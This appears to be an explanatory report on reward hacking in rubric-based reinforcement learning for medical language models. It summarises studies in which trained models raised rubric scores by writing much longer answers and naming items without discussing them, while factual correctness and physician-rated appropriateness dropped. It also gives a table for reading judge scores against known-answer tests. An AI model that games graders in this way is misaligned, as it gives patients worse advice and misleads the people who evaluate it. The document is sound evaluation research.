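Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions. In the medical run with their stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share of the rubric that answers satisfied rose from 29% to 43%, and average length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Three frontier models then compared the answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78% when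 the rubric was withheld.

The same three judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7. They scored the trained model higher for completeness (up from 4.56 to 5.63) but lower for factual correctness (down from 4.85 to 4.00) and conciseness (down from 5.71 to 2.80). On the correctness scale, 5 means one or two minor errors and 3 means three or four errors.

A separate count of factual claims complicates the accuracy result. For a given prompt, higher rubric scores during training went with more claims (a correlation of 0.42) and more incorrect claims (0.18), but not with a higher *share* of incorrect claims (−0.03). So the model may not have become less reliable per statement, but it made many more statements, and a patient reading the answer would see more false ones. A test with an answer key could help show whether the model lost knowledge or says too much.

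Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics themselves encouraged this. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain and under 9% to things it should avoid. It is much easier to list the symptoms an answer should mention than every way it could be wrong. A weaker training judge made the problem worse. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three frontier models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training, while it stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger judge.

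The judges' preference for the original model depends partly on their instructions, which were to score a long list with several wrong items below a short, fully accurate answer. Different wording might have produced a smaller reversal. All these accuracy ratings also come from models, so errors that the judges share would go unnoticed.

### When shorter answers are no better

The obvious suspect in that study is length. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this suspicion by training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and scoring it in two ways. Coverage is the score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, under checklists written for each question. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians wrote and that the training never used, such as whether an emergency referral is clear or lost in the text. A judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied both sets:

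| Version of the model | Length (characters) | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3,000 | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Ordinary rubric training | 11,700 | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same, with a lower length limit | 6,800 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Criteria in groups, partial credit | 11,500 | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| Criteria in groups, all or nothing | 9,800 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Ordinary training, strong penalty for drift | 4,100 | 28.4 | 49.3 |

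Ordinary rubric training raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case. Making the answers 42% shorter raised appropriateness by about one point, which is within the variation between training runs.

The paper concludes that length is "the vehicle, not the cause". The shorter variant alone doesn't establish that, because its answers were still more than twice as long as before training. The version with grouped criteria and partial credit provides better evidence, because its answers were almost as long as those from ordinary rubric training but scored 10 points higher on appropriateness. Length therefore can't explain the whole collapse, though it may explain some of it, since the physicians' criteria penalize burying the main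 point and none of the versions with long answers got back to 54.1. The strong penalty for drift from the starting model recovered most of the loss, but it did so by preventing much of the learning.

The researchers blame the practice of scoring each criterion separately and adding up the points, which lets an answer that misses the crucial decision make up for it with easier items. To check this, they edited the untrained model's answers and measured the change in reward on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Grouping the criteria, so that meeting one earns little unless the answer also meets the others in its group, removed much of the incentive.

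Appropriateness fell by 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge but by only 8 with a model from the same family as the training judge, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians' gradings nearly as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement), though it did worse on complex responses.

Exam questions would have revealed little of this. On MedQA, a set of questions from medical exams, the same training lowered accuracy from 65.2% to 62.6%. An 8-billion-parameter version lost only 0.2 points on MedQA, but its appropriateness score fell from 62.5 to 29.5. These models kept nearly all their medical knowledge and still gave worse advice, so steady exam accuracy doesn't show that a model still uses its knowledge well in open-ended answers.

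These results bear only indirectly on length-controlled scores, because they are rubric scores rather than win rates against a baseline. Still, the ordinary and shorter versions had almost the same fault at very different lengths. A length adjustment would probably lower the ordinary version's score more, so the shorter version would look less inflated without being any more appropriate. Training may have taught the model to include the wrong things, which it can do at any length, and we can't tell whether this happened from the share of a gain that remains after the adjustment.

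### Reading the three results together

*MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) reports a raw score, a length-adjusted score and results on tests with known answers for the same model. The model is Apertus-70B, fine-tuned on medical answers that another model had written. It was trained to imitate example answers rather than on preferences, but the same checks apply. Its HealthBench score rose from 39.4 to 49.3. After adjustment for length, the score rose from 35.7 to 40.3, a little under half of the raw gain. The average on four sets of medical exam questions rose by 5.3 points. The medical content of the model's answers therefore very likely improved, but by less than the raw score suggests.

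Yet the model's score on IFEval, the instruction-following test, fell by at least 17.6 points. It is better to report the known-answer tests separately, because an average would have mixed this loss with the gain in medicine. For EuroLLM-22B, another model in the study, a panel of three judges preferred the fine-tuned version to the original, with a win rate of 59.2%, but its exam average rose by only 0.2 points, well within the margin of error.

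A higher score on known-answer tests is evidence of improvement only if the training data didn't contain the questions. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues searched their 600,361 training examples for overlap with the evaluation data and removed 4,197, mostly test questions from two public medical benchmarks.

Calling a result flat is reasonable only if the test could have detected a change that mattered, and a small test can miss a real change. If two models each get about half the questions right, the difference between their scores must be roughly 10 points to rule out chance on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,000, a little over one point is enough.

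The table gives the most defensible interpretation of each combination, assuming that both checkpoints took the same tests and that the tests are relevant to what the developer says has improved. Where that interpretation is style exploitation, it also needs evidence that the judge rewards the style and that training made the model use it more.

| Judge scores | Known-answer tests up | Known-answer tests flat | Known-answer tests down |
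|---|---|---|---|
| Raw up, adjusted up | Substance improved, though style may still account for part of the win-rate gain. | Unresolved: open-ended answers may be better, or the judge may like a style that the adjustment misses. Have people check the answers. | A trade-off at best. The judge likes the answers more, but the model lost something the tests measure. |
| Raw up, adjusted flat | Substance improved, and the extra length may be part of how. The win rate can't show how much. | Style exploitation is the likeliest explanation, unless the extra text helps in ways the tests don't cover. | Style exploitation, with a loss of substance that the raw score hid. |
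| Raw flat, adjusted up | Substance improved while answers became shorter or plainer, which hid the gain from the judge. | The model wins as often with less length or formatting. That is useful, but doesn't show greater ability. | The model kept its appeal with less length or formatting but lost ability. Check whether the cuts removed needed content. |
| Raw flat, adjusted flat | Substance improved in a way the judge doesn't reward. | No evidence that training changed anything that matters. | Substance got worse and the judge missed it. |
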